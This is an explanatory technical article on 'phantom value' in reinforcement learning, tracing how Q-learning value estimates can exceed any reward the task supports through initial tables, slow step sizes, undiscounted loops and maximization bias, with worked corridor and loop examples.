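# Phantom value in reinforcement learning: value estimates that no reward supports

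## Reward, value and bootstrapping

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Many of its methods store a prediction of future reward for every situation the agent can meet. Phantom value is the part of such a prediction that no reward in the task supports. *Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, 2010) applied one of the best-known methods to roulette, where a one-dollar bet loses about five cents on average. With the simpler of two step-size rules, the stored value of every bet was above $22 after 100,000 rounds of updates.

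### States, returns and values

At each step the agent is in a state s, which describes its situation, such as a position on a board or the image on a screen. The agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a new state s′ and a reward r, which is a single number. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions, and gives a probability to each action in each state.

What the agent tries to maximize is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

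G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after two intermediate steps adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the return. Discounting also limits the value of any state. If no single reward exceeds R, no return exceeds R/(1 − γ), which is 10R at γ = 0.9. A stored value above that limit must be wrong, whatever the agent does.

The value of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in s and follows π afterwards. V∗ and Q∗ are the same quantities under the best possible policy. All of these are facts about the task that the agent has no access to. It stores only value estimates, written V(s) and Q(s, a) without the superscripts. Unlike reward, which comes from the environment, a value estimate is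 a prediction and can be wrong.

True values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation. It has one form for a fixed policy and another for the best policy:

V^π(s) = E[ r + γ V^π(s′) ]

Q∗(s, a) = E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q∗(s′, a′) ]

E is an average over chance, and the max is the value of the best action available in the next state. In words, a state's value is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls this result fundamental because it replaces an infinite sum of rewards with a relation between neighboring states, and because the optimal values are the only solution of the second equation.

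An agent that does not know the odds of the environment cannot compute those averages, but it can nudge its estimates towards them after every step. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does this for state values:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989, does it for action values:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Each update moves the estimate towards a target, which is r + γV(s′) or r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. A set of estimates is a fixed point of the rule if the update leaves it unchanged on average.

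Only one part of the target, r, comes from the environment. The rest is another of the agent's own estimates. Updating one estimate towards a target that contains another is called bootstrapping. Monte Carlo estimation instead uses the sum of the rewards received by the end of the episode as the target, so it needs no second estimate. Murphy explains that this target is noisy because each return adds up many chance events. The method also cannot learn anything until the episode is over.

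### A reward moving back along a chain

Murphy illustrates Q-learning on a vertical corridor of three states, S1, S2 and S3. The agent can move up or down. Moving down from S3 ends the episode and gives a reward of 1; every other move gives 0. We set γ = 0.9 and α = 1, so that each update replaces the old estimate with the target, and start all estimates at 0. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the agent starts each episode in S1 and moves straight down.

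In the first episode the moves from S1 and S2 have targets of 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so nothing changes. The move from S3 has a target of 1, because the reward is 1 and nothing follows the end of an episode. In the second episode the move from S2 leads to a state whose best estimate is now 1:

Q(S2, down) ← 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

The third episode carries the value one state further, to 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

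| After episode | Q(S1, down) | Q(S2, down) | Q(S3, down) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

These are the true values, and further episodes don't change them. With a step size of 0.5, the estimates would approach them gradually, and the entry for S3 would go to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Monte Carlo estimation with a step size of 1 would have filled in all three entries after one episode.

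The move from S2 gave no reward, but the estimate for S2 rose from 0 to 0.9. Apart from the zero reward, the only input to that update was the estimate stored for S3, which was 1. If that 1 had been a mistake, S2 would still have risen to 0.9 and S1 to 0.81, because the update rule treats correct and false estimates the same way.

### Tables, networks and past experience

In the corridor, each pair of state and action has its own entry in a lookup table, and changing one entry does not affect the others. Tables become useless when the states are, for example, screen images, because almost every image is new. The usual solution is function approximation, in which a formula with adjustable weights, now mostly a neural network, takes the state as input and produces the estimate. Because all states share the same weights, an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, including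 states the agent has never visited.

Methods also differ in which policy they evaluate. On-policy learning estimates the value of the policy that generates the data. SARSA, the on-policy relative of Q-learning, uses the agent's actual next action in its target. Off-policy learning estimates the value of a different policy. Q-learning is off-policy because its target assumes the next action with the highest estimated value, even when the agent takes another action to explore. It can therefore learn from old logs or another agent's records, which is a considerable practical advantage. However, its targets can also include value estimates for actions the agent never tries. Function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning are together called the deadly triad, because combining them can make value estimates grow without limit.

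Deep Q-networks (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games from the screen, popularized two more techniques, experience replay and target networks. In experience replay, the agent stores its transitions, each a record of s, a, r and s′, in a buffer and trains on random samples from it. Each transition can then be used many times, and successive training examples are less alike than successive moments of play. A target network is a second copy of the network that supplies the estimate inside the target. Without it, every change to the weights would also move the target that the change was meant to approach. DQN freezes the copy and periodically copies the main network's weights into it, while other implementations update it as a slow moving average of the main network. A target network slows the circular dependence between estimates but doesn't remove it, because the copy eventually takes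 on whatever values the main network has.

Q-learning uses the maximum estimated value over all next actions. This is easy to find with two actions but hard when actions are continuous, such as the torque on a robot's joint. In actor-critic methods, the critic holds the value estimates, and the actor is a separate policy that produces actions and adjusts them toward higher estimated value. "Critic" can also refer more generally to whatever holds the value estimates, whether a table or a network.

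### What a stored value leaves out

Neuroscientists use "caching" to mean storing long-run value as a single number. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, contrast it with planning, in which an agent uses a model of the task to work out the consequences of each action whenever it has to choose. Choosing with cached values takes little computation because the agent only compares numbers, but those numbers are "divorced from the outcomes themselves". An entry of 0.81 doesn't show whether the reward is food or money, or whether it is an immediate reward of 0.81 or a reward of 1 two steps later.

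No one can tell from a value alone which rewards it came from. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proved this with a task in which the agent first moves to one of two states and can then collect a reward of 2 from either. Both first moves have a value of 2, so someone who sees only the value of the starting state cannot tell which route the agent will take or which of the two rewards the 2 stands for. The theorem covers tasks with more than one optimal policy, but the problem is wider, because many combinations of rewards and delays add up to the same number.

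A stored value's provenance consists of the rewards it derives from. Whether those rewards exist does not depend on whether the agent keeps a record of them. The entry of 0.81 for moving down from S1 can therefore have four different histories.

An agent can record where its values come from if it does so while it learns. Yau and colleagues add a "belief map" to Q-learning. For every action value, the agent also stores the discounted number of times it expects to take each action in each state from then on. It updates the map by the same rule as the value. In the corridor, the map for moving down from S1 would hold 1 for that move itself, 0.9 for the move from S2 and 0.81 for the move from S3. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that move and adding the results gives 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, which traces the stored value to the one reward at the end of the corridor.

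The map matches the value exactly only when both are stored in tables and start at zero. A network starts with random weights, so no reward produced its first estimates, and the map need not add up to them. Other methods break the value down differently. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns a separate prediction for each future time step, which shows when rewards are expected, up to some horizon. Reward decomposition keeps a separate Q-value for each type of reward.

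A value estimate usually comes from real reward, but the agent keeps no record of the source. The 0.81, for example, is correct and came from the reward at the end of the corridor. Running the agent from S1 and measuring its return would confirm the estimate. The missing record does not harm the agent's decisions as long as the task does not change.

A value estimate can outlast the reward it was learned from. Suppose the reward at the end of the corridor disappears after training, and the agent then practices only the last move, starting from S3. Its entry for S3 drops to 0, but its entries for S2 and S1 stay at 0.9 and 0.81 because the agent has not updated them. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) describes an experiment with the same structure, in which people relearned the second half of each of two routes without seeing the starting states again. A learner with only cached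 values would still prefer the start of the route that used to be better. A similar lag occurs in simulated agents that can explore. In *Temporally Extended Successor Representations* (2022), agents without a model kept returning to a reward's old location for many episodes after it had moved, which made them less likely to find the new one.

Animals behave in comparable ways. Rats that have learned to press a lever for food press less after experimenters make the food unattractive, provided the training was moderate. After long training on a single lever and a single food, they press about as much as before in tests where they receive no food and so can't learn from the outcome. Daw and colleagues attribute this to a shift from planning to cached values. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, reviews a related result on second-order cues. Animals first learned that a light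 predicts food and then, without food present, that a tone predicts the light. When the food lost its appeal, they stopped responding to the light but continued to respond to the tone. The tone had never preceded food, so it must have gained its value through the light, much as S1 gained its value through S2, although that value still originated in real food.

Now suppose that the corridor never gave any reward, and that the entry for S3 is 1 for some other reason, perhaps because it was initialized to an arbitrary number. Bootstrapping passes this error back just as it passed back the reward, and S1 ends up at 0.81. This is phantom value, measured as the amount by which Q(s, a) exceeds Q∗(s, a), the most that any policy could expect to collect after that action. Overestimation is a broader term for any excess over the true value. An estimate may be too high for the agent's current policy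 but still describe reward that a better policy would obtain, in which case it is an overestimate that contains no phantom value.

A value whose reward is gone is as unsupported by the current task as one that never had a reward, and they differ only in their histories. In this corridor, both would disappear after a few ordinary episodes. The next move down from S3 has a target of 0, so its entry falls to 0, and the values of earlier states are then corrected in turn. A phantom value therefore lasts only if something keeps producing it.

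The roulette case shows why the measure refers to expected reward. Some of the simulated bets won, so a full record would trace the $22 back to payouts that occurred, with the lucky ones given too much weight. But every bet loses money on average. The best an agent can do after placing one is to walk away from the table, so a typical bet is worth about minus five cents, and all of the $22 is phantom.

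## How unsupported value fades in exact tables (1989–2003)

Before a Q-learning agent has seen any reward, its table holds a number for every action in every state. Programmers often choose zero, but some choose random or deliberately high numbers, and even zero is too high in a task where every path ends in a penalty. In an exact table, where updating one entry leaves the others unchanged, ordinary updates gradually remove this unsupported value as long as the discount factor is below 1 and the agent keeps returning to every entry. How long that takes depends heavily on the step size. With one common choice of step size, more than half of the initial value can remain after 100,000 updates.

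### What an entry consists of

The simplest case is a fixed policy π and a learner that knows the odds of the environment. It updates all states at once, with a step size of 1 and true averages in place of samples. One such round is a backup. If V₀ is the initial table and s₁ is the state that follows s, the first backup gives

V₁(s) = E[ r₀ + γV₀(s₁) ]

The second backup has V₁ in its target, and V₁ already contains one reward:

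V₂(s) = E[ r₀ + γV₁(s₁) ] = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V₀(s₂) ]

After k backups, the same substitution gives

Vₖ(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ ] + γᵏ E[ V₀(sₖ) ]

The first term is the discounted reward of the next k steps, and the second is the initial value of the state the agent has reached by then. These are the only two terms, so any value that does not come from reward must be left over from the initial table.

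The leftover is not all phantom, because it stands in for the rewards after step k, which the backups have not yet reached. Subtracting the true value from both sides isolates the error:

Vₖ(s) − V^π(s) = γᵏ E[ V₀(sₖ) − V^π(sₖ) ]

Each backup multiplies the initial error by γ. At γ = 0.95, 90 backups bring it below 1% of its original size. If each backup uses the best action instead of following a fixed policy, the largest excess in the table still shrinks by at least that factor.

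A real agent has only samples, and it moves each estimate part of the way to its target. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) gives an equally exact split for this case and explains it as a card game. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and step size of one update. The cards are stacked in order, with the latest on top, above a bottom card that holds the initial table. To value one entry, a player searches down from the top for the first card with that state and action, then flips a coin whose probability of heads is the card's step size. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state, picks the best action there and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and looks for an earlier one with the same state and action. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the initial value and stops. Watkins and Dayan proved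 that the best expected discounted total in this game equals the agent's stored value.

Suppose the entry for the corridor's last move, which has a reward of 1, starts at 4 and the step size is 0.5. Three updates take the entry to 2.5, 1.75 and 1.375. In the card game, the three cards have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the bottom card has the remaining 0.125. So 0.875 of the entry comes from recorded rewards and 0.125 × 4 = 0.5 comes from the initial table. Since the true value is 1, the phantom part is 0.375.

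The cards record the rewards that the agent happened to receive, which can be higher than average. An entry can therefore be too high even when nothing remains of its initial value. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value at each step favors estimates raised by lucky rewards, an effect known as maximization bias.

### The convergence theorem

Watkins had outlined a proof that Q-learning converges in a 1989 thesis, and the 1992 paper gave it in full. The theorem has these conditions:

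- The agent keeps its values in a lookup table, with finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards have a fixed upper limit on their size, and γ is below 1.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each pair of state and action, the step sizes lie between 0 and 1, their sum is infinite (Σα = ∞), and the sum of their squares is finite (Σα² < ∞).

Every entry Q(s, a) then converges to Q∗(s, a) with probability 1, so phantom value disappears in the limit, whatever the table's initial values.

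The proof follows from the card game. As the deck grows, the rewards and transitions on the cards approach those of the real task, and a player who starts at the top becomes less and less likely to reach the bottom card within any given number of moves. Discounting makes everything after those moves, including the initial values, nearly worthless.

The infinite sum of the step sizes lets the updates erase any starting value, and the finite sum of their squares makes the random noise average out. A step size of 1/n at the n-th update satisfies both conditions, and so does 1/n^ω for any ω between 1/2 and 1. A step size of 1/n² shrinks too quickly to satisfy the first condition, and in the loop described below it would preserve 92% of the initial value forever. A constant step size fails the second condition because the sum of its squares is infinite.

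*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) lists several published convergence proofs with serious gaps, and uses the proof assistant Lean to check that Q-learning converges. The checked result covers an agent with a fixed policy that can get from any state and action to any other without falling into a rigid cycle. The step sizes are 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1, where t counts all of the agent's steps. Most modern programs also count this way, but older proofs often counted the visits to each table entry separately.

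A table keeps phantom value within bounds even before its estimates converge. Lee, Hu and He (2021), in *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning*, rely on a known result that no entry can exceed the larger of the biggest reward and the biggest initial value, divided by 1 − γ. The bound is tighter in a task with no reward. Each new entry is then a weighted average of the old entry and γ times some other entry, so bootstrapping can copy value from one state to another but cannot raise the highest positive number in the table.

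### How slow the limit can be

Take a single state with a single action that leads back to the same state and gives no reward. Its true value is 0. The Q-learning update is

Q ← Q + α(0 + γQ − Q) = [1 − α(1 − γ)] Q

At γ = 0.95, an update with step size α multiplies the entry by 1 − 0.05α. After n updates, the remaining fraction of the original value is the product of these factors, which is close to e^(−0.05S), where S is the sum of the n step sizes.

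With α = 1/n, about 55% of the unsupported value remains after 100,000 updates. The step sizes sum to about ln n + 0.58, so the remaining share is about 0.97 × n^(−0.05), or 0.97 × 0.562 at n = 100,000. With α = n^(−0.8), the step sizes sum to about 5n^0.2 − 4.4, which is 45.6 after 100,000 updates, so the remaining share is about e^(−0.05 × 45.6), or 10%. With a constant step size of 0.1, each update multiplies the entry by 0.995, so 0.7% remains after 1,000 updates.

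| Step size at update n | Left after 1,000 updates | Left after 100,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 69% | 55% |
| n^(−0.8) | 46% | 10% |
| 20/(n + 20) | 2% | 0.02% |
| 0.1, falling in a straight line to 0 at the last update | 8% | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| 0.1, constant | 0.7% | below 10⁻²⁰⁰ |

With a step size of 1/n, each halving of the remaining unsupported value multiplies the total number of updates needed by 2^(1/(1−γ)). That factor is 2²⁰, about a million, at γ = 0.95, and 2¹⁰⁰ at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.95, reducing the value to 1% of its initial level would take about 5 × 10³⁹ updates, compared with 2.7 million for a step size of n^(−0.8) and 919 for the constant step size.

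Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, proved that this contrast holds for Q-learning in general. With a step size of 1/t^ω and ω between 1/2 and 1, learning time is polynomial in 1/(1 − γ). With 1/t it can be exponential in 1/(1 − γ), as they showed with a simple example. A few years earlier, Szepesvari's *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* had derived a convergence rate of 1/t^(R(1−γ)) for the error when R(1−γ) is below 1/2. R is how often the agent tries its rarest state-action pair divided by how often it tries its most frequent one. In the loop R is 1 and the exponent is 0.05, as above. If the agent tries the rarest pair a tenth as often as the most frequent one, the exponent drops to 0.005.

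The delay can determine what an agent does. If the loop also has an exit that pays 1 and ends the episode, staying is worth at most 0.95, because the agent can still leave on the next step, so it should leave at once. But suppose the entry for staying starts at 5, and the agent has tried the exit once and correctly values it at 1. An agent that always takes the action with the higher estimate will stay, collecting no reward, until the entry for staying drops below 1. That takes 322 updates with a constant step size of 0.1, about 21,000 with n^(−0.8), and about 50 trillion with 1/n.

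Part of the trouble with 1/n is its scale. For the schedule 20/(n + 20), the product for the loop simplifies to 20/(n + 20), which falls below 1% after 1,980 updates. The 2026 paper *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* has a matching condition for a relative of TD learning that estimates the whole spread of returns. With a step size of c/(t + t₀), its guarantee requires c to exceed a threshold, so that each stretch of training removes enough of the error inherited from the one before. A programmer therefore has to fit c to the task.

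Constant steps remove old errors quickly but keep adding new ones. Suppose the loop gives a reward of +1 or −1 on the toss of a fair coin. Its true value is still 0, but with α = 0.1 the entry keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 1. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LD2Z learning rate and its generalization* (2026) analyzes the compromise in the fourth row of the table, a step size that falls linearly to zero. The effect of the initial values then fades exponentially, nearly as with constant steps, and the estimates still settle on the true values, but the programmer has to fix the number of updates in advance.

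Rarely visited entries are the slowest to improve under any of these schedules. For constant step sizes, Lee, Hu and He derived an error bound that is multiplied by 1 − α·d(1 − γ) at each step the agent takes, where d is the probability of the rarest state-action pair. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.95 and a pair that comes up once in 1,000 steps, up to 61% of the initial error can remain after 100,000 steps under this bound. *Switching Theory for Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) later replaced such bounds, which can be too pessimistic, with an exact worst-case rate, equal to the slowest rate under any single deterministic policy.

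The same arithmetic applies to errors that arise during training, because the table's current values are the initial values for all later updates. This may explain part of a result in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (Wagenbach and Sabatelli, 2022). They trained agents on a nine-square grid where each move before the goal gives a reward of −12 or +10 at random and reaching the goal gives 5. Q-learning overestimated the value of the start by about 14.4 with a decaying step size, but by only about 0.1 with a constant step size of 0.05. The random rewards and the maximum in the target created the error, but a shrinking step size also makes early errors harder to remove.

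These lessons do not carry over directly to neural networks. In *An Investigation Into the Effect of the Learning Rate on Overestimation Bias*, Chen, Schomaker and Wiering trained networks to navigate mazes and saw overestimation at high learning rates but not at low ones. Decaying the learning rate improved the estimates. States in a network share weights, so a large update for one state also disturbs the values of others.

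### Where the guarantee fails

At γ = 1, the loop with a single action and no reward has the Bellman equation V = 0 + V, which every number solves. The update multiplies the entry by 1, so an initial value of 5 stays at 5 under any step size.

Bertsekas (2015), in *Value and Policy Iteration in Optimal Control and Adaptive Dynamic Programming*, notes that, without discounting, adding a positive constant to any solution of the Bellman equation produces another solution. Fixing the value of the final state at zero, as most programs do, rules out this uniform shift, but it does not rule out unsupported value in states where the agent can loop with zero total reward.

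Unsupported value can persist in a loop with an exit. If staying gives a reward of 0 and leaving gives a reward of 1, the equation for the loop's value is V = max(V, 1). The true value is 1, but every number above 1 also satisfies this equation. An agent whose entry for staying starts at 5 has a target of max(5, 1) = 5, so it stays forever, and further experience in the loop never changes the entry. Bertsekas and Yu (2013) analyze this problem in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, using costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

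If leaving carries a penalty instead, the best choice is to stay, and the true value is 0. Bertsekas and Yu show that repeated backups reach this value only if they start from it. An estimate that starts above the value of leaving never changes, and one that starts below rises to the value of leaving. *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* (2016) reports the same stalling in a method that alternates a few backups with improvements to the policy.

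Without discounting, either of two conditions restores a unique answer. The 1992 proof extends to γ = 1 if every policy eventually traps the agent in a goal state, because guaranteed termination then plays the same role as discounting. *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* gives a weaker condition, which requires that some policy is certain to reach the end and that any policy that might never reach it has a total reward of minus infinity from at least one state. A small penalty for staying in a loop is enough. If each step in the loop has a reward of −0.01, each backup lowers the false value of 5 by 0.01, and after 400 backups it reaches 1, the reward for exiting.

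Discounting does not correct an entry that the agent never updates. In the card game, an untried action has only the bottom card, so its stored value is all initial value. Suppose that S3 in the corridor has a second action, jump, which gives no reward and ends the episode, and that its entry starts at 2. If the agent learns from records in which nobody jumps, the target for moving down from S2 is always 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The entry for S2 settles at 1.8 and the entry for S1 at 1.62, twice its true value, and further updates do not correct either one.

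An agent that chooses its own actions is safer from this error, because the inflated entry leads it to jump, and jumping corrects the entry. Values that are too low are not corrected this way, because the agent avoids the action and may never learn that it was good. This is one reason the theorem requires every action to be tried.

### Three tests for phantom value

The easiest test compares each estimate with the largest return that the task allows. If R is the largest reward per step, any estimate above R/(1 − γ) contains phantom value, and a limit on episode length lowers this ceiling. Wagenbach and Sabatelli also trained a deep Q-network to balance a pole on a cart, with a reward of 1 per step for at most 200 steps. At γ = 0.999 the return cannot exceed about 181, but the network overestimated the value of the starting state by 1,459, so the test detects the error. The test misses the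 error on their nine-square grid, where the ceiling is 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200 and the estimate for the start was only 14.75, although the true value is 0.36. An undiscounted task without a time limit has no such ceiling.

A stricter test is to run the trained agent many times from the same state and compare the average total discounted reward with the stored value. This would reveal the error in the grid estimate, but one or two runs would not be enough, because the random payments give a single return a standard deviation of about 20, which is larger than the error. Averaging 100 runs reduces the standard error to about 2, which is small enough to make the error clear.

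However, the gap may be overestimation without phantom value, because a better policy might collect the predicted reward. The comparison also covers only the states and actions the agent visits, so it would have missed the untried jump. To test the jump's table entry, the tester has to force the agent to jump.

The third test is to set all rewards to zero and train again from the same initial table. No policy can now earn anything, so any positive estimate that remains is phantom, and we can tell this without knowing the best policy. The test exposes step sizes that make learning slow, free loops, and entries that never receive an update. But a table that starts at zero will stay at zero, because every target is 0 + γ × 0, so it passes even if it would do badly in the real task. Without rewards, the agent may also visit different states and miss the ones where the problem arose.

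The test's most serious gap is that it can miss false value caused by noise. On the nine-square grid, random rewards led the original agent to overestimate the value of the start by about 14. Setting those rewards to zero also removes the randomness, so the test would find little or no false value. A better version for such tasks subtracts only the average from each reward. On the grid, each move before the goal would then give a reward of −11 or +11, and the goal would give 0. The true value of every state would still be zero, but the noise would remain.

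## How the maximum of noisy estimates creates value (1993)

Q-learning puts the highest estimate for the next state into its target. If the estimates contain random errors, the highest one is more likely to be too high than too low, so the target is too high on average. *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) identified this effect as a major reason why Q-learning often failed with neural networks, even networks that could represent a good set of values. Thrun and Schwartz had seen these failures in their own work, on tasks from robot control to chess. In an exact table without rewards, updates can't raise the highest positive value, but random errors can raise it and keep it high for as long as they last.

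### Why the errors do not cancel

Suppose the next state has two actions, both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The four combinations are equally likely. In three of them at least one estimate is 1, so the maximum is 1. In the fourth, both are −1. The average maximum is therefore (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, although each estimate is correct on average.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which concerns convex functions, those whose graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. For such a function, the average of the outputs is at least as large as the output for the average input. The maximum is convex, and Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, writes the consequence for noisy action values Q̂ as

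E[ maxₐ Q̂(s′, a) ] ≥ maxₐ E[ Q̂(s′, a) ]

If the estimates are right on average, the right-hand side is the true value of the best action. Q-learning instead uses samples of the left-hand side. The difference between the two sides is the maximization bias.

### How large the bias is

Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the bias but not its size. To calculate the size, Thrun and Schwartz treat each output of the network as a correct value plus an error. The errors are independent of each other and uniformly distributed between −ε and ε, so they average zero. If the next state has n actions with the same correct value, the target is too high by an average of

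γc, where c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

The formula follows from the average position of the highest of n random points. If n points fall at random on a line from 0 to 1, they divide it on average into n + 1 equal parts, so the highest lies at n/(n + 1) on average. Stretching the line to run from −ε to ε moves that average to −ε + 2εn/(n + 1), which equals c. The factor γ appears because the target discounts the next state's value.

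With one action there is no bias. With two actions c is a third of ε, with five it is two thirds, and with very many it approaches ε, the largest error possible. Errors that follow a bell curve have no such limit, so the bias keeps growing with the number of actions, though slowly. *QSIM* (2026), which studies agents that choose actions jointly, gives an upper bound on the bias of σ√(2 ln M) for M joint actions and errors with standard deviation σ. The bound is 2.1σ for one agent with ten actions and only 4.8σ for five such agents, which have 100,000 joint actions.

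The formula for c gives the worst case because it assumes that all actions are equally good. Raising an inferior action's true value to that of the best action leaves the true maximum unchanged but makes the raised action more likely to have the highest estimate, so the average maximum estimate can only rise. If the best action leads by more than 2ε, no combination of errors can put another action ahead, and the bias is zero. For two actions with a smaller gap g, the bias before discounting is (2ε − g)³/(24ε²), so a gap of ε reduces it by seven eighths compared with no gap.

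Rawat measured the same effect for bell-curve errors by simulating 400,000 draws for each case:

| Actions | Standard deviation of errors | Bias, all actions equal | Bias, best action ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.141 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.356 | 0.002 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 0.517 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.566 | 0.202 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.423 | 0.666 |
| 32 | 1 | 2.070 | 1.157 |

Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to come close to its worst case in fine-grained navigation, where several movements lead to almost equally good places. They expected a smaller bias in board games, which often offer few good moves.

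### A lasting value without any reward

The agent stores each target and builds later targets on it, so a single target that is too high by γc can be serious, even though γc is always smaller than the largest error. Thrun and Schwartz did not work through a task without rewards, but their formula is enough to do so.

Take a state with five actions, all of which lead back to the same state and give no reward. Every true value is 0. Set ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, and let every update read the five estimates with fresh errors. Then c = 0.1 × 4/6 = 0.067. If all five stored values equal q, the average target is

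0 + γ(q + c) = 0.95 × (q + 0.067)

Starting from q = 0, the first round of averaged updates raises the stored values to 0.063. The second round discounts that amount and adds another 0.063, which gives 0.124. The values reach 0.51 after 10 rounds, 1.17 after 50 and 1.26 after 100. They stop rising where discounting removes as much as the errors add, at

q = γc/(1 − γ) = 0.95 × 0.067/0.05 ≈ 1.27

This is a fixed point of the average update. It is almost 13 times the largest error in any single estimate, and all of it is phantom value. Starting the table at 5 would not change the result, because the values would fall to 1.27 and stop there. In this task, further training would remove all the initial value from an exact table, but here it maintains the false value because every update adds new error.

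The result depends strongly on the discount factor γ, because the bias in a single target is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). With the same errors, the stored value would settle at 0.07 for γ = 0.5 and at 6.6 for γ = 0.99.

This process depends on the maximum. If the target used the average of the five estimates, the errors would cancel and the stored values would shrink to zero. In *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of target in a small task with two successive choices. They added fresh bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every estimate inside the target. Q-learning's estimates settled above the true values. A SARSA-style learner, which averages over the actions its policy might take, learned more slowly but was barely affected by the noise. The excess in Q-learning grew with the noise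 and shrank when they widened the gap between the rewards for the final actions.

### Which errors last

The phantom value lasts only as long as the estimation errors. When values are stored in a table and the conditions of the 1992 convergence theorem hold, the bias eventually disappears, although values can be too high before then. *ADDQ* (2025) derives a lower bound on the overestimation in a simple task with random rewards and a step size of 1/n. The bound rises with the noise and the number of actions.

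With a constant step size, the estimates keep fluctuating, so the bias is permanent. According to *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (2024), the estimates vary around a mean that differs from the true values by an amount roughly proportional to the step size. Averaging the estimates over many updates does not remove this difference.

Thrun and Schwartz also point out that a neural network of fixed size usually retains some error however long it trains. They expected overestimation to fade in methods that store every example, because these can in principle reduce their error towards zero.

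The bias also arises when the errors are permanent rather than fresh at every update. If each of the five actions always kept the same error, the stored value would settle at 19 times the highest of the five errors. This value again averages 1.27 over many draws. Differences between the actions' errors matter more. If all five actions always shared a single error, the maximum would contain that one error, which is as often negative as positive, so there would be no bias.

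Thrun and Schwartz assumed independent errors and acknowledged that real networks rarely have them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved a lower bound on the overestimate without assuming independence. If m actions are equally good, their errors sum to zero, and the average squared error is C > 0, then the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), whatever caused the errors. For five actions with errors of the size used above, the bound is 0.029, compared with an average overestimate of 0.067 for independent errors.

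An estimate that is too high is also more likely to be selected for the target and copied to earlier states, while one that is too low drops out if another action has a higher estimate. Lee and colleagues proved that if the initial errors of Q-learning average zero, the average error of every entry is zero or positive at every later step. In *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, Lee (2026) derived separate upper limits for positive and negative errors, and the limit for positive errors can shrink more slowly. Because these are only upper limits, positive errors need not last longer in every run, but Lee constructed examples in which they do.

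### Uniform and uneven excess

Overestimation does not always lead to bad decisions. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that adding the same amount to every value leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, so the agent acts as it would with correct values. In the task with five worthless actions, the agent estimates the value of every action as 1.27, but this error does not reduce its reward.

The excess usually differs between states, though, partly because states offer different numbers of actions, a case that Lee and colleagues single out as a problem. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 0.05 and stop, or enter a room where every action ends the episode without reward. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, a room with two actions appears to be worth 0.032, so the agent correctly takes the reward. A room with five actions appears to be worth 0.063, so the agent enters it and gets no reward.

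Another reason is that the target for an action that ends the episode contains only its reward, so it has no maximization bias, while the targets for actions that prolong the episode do. If the loop with five worthless actions also has a sixth that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the agent should take the sixth immediately. But as long as the five stored values are below 1.27, their average target, which is at least γ(q + c), is higher than they are, so they keep rising past 1 to 1.27. At that point the noisy estimates for staying lie between 1.17 and 1.37 and those for leaving lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so an agent that picks the highest estimate never leaves and never receives a reward.

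Staying has a true value of 0.95 when the exit is available, so 0.32 of the estimated 1.27 is phantom value, which is enough to reverse the agent's choice. An exact table can trap an agent in such a loop only if the value of staying starts too high, but errors in the estimates can trap it even if that value starts at zero.

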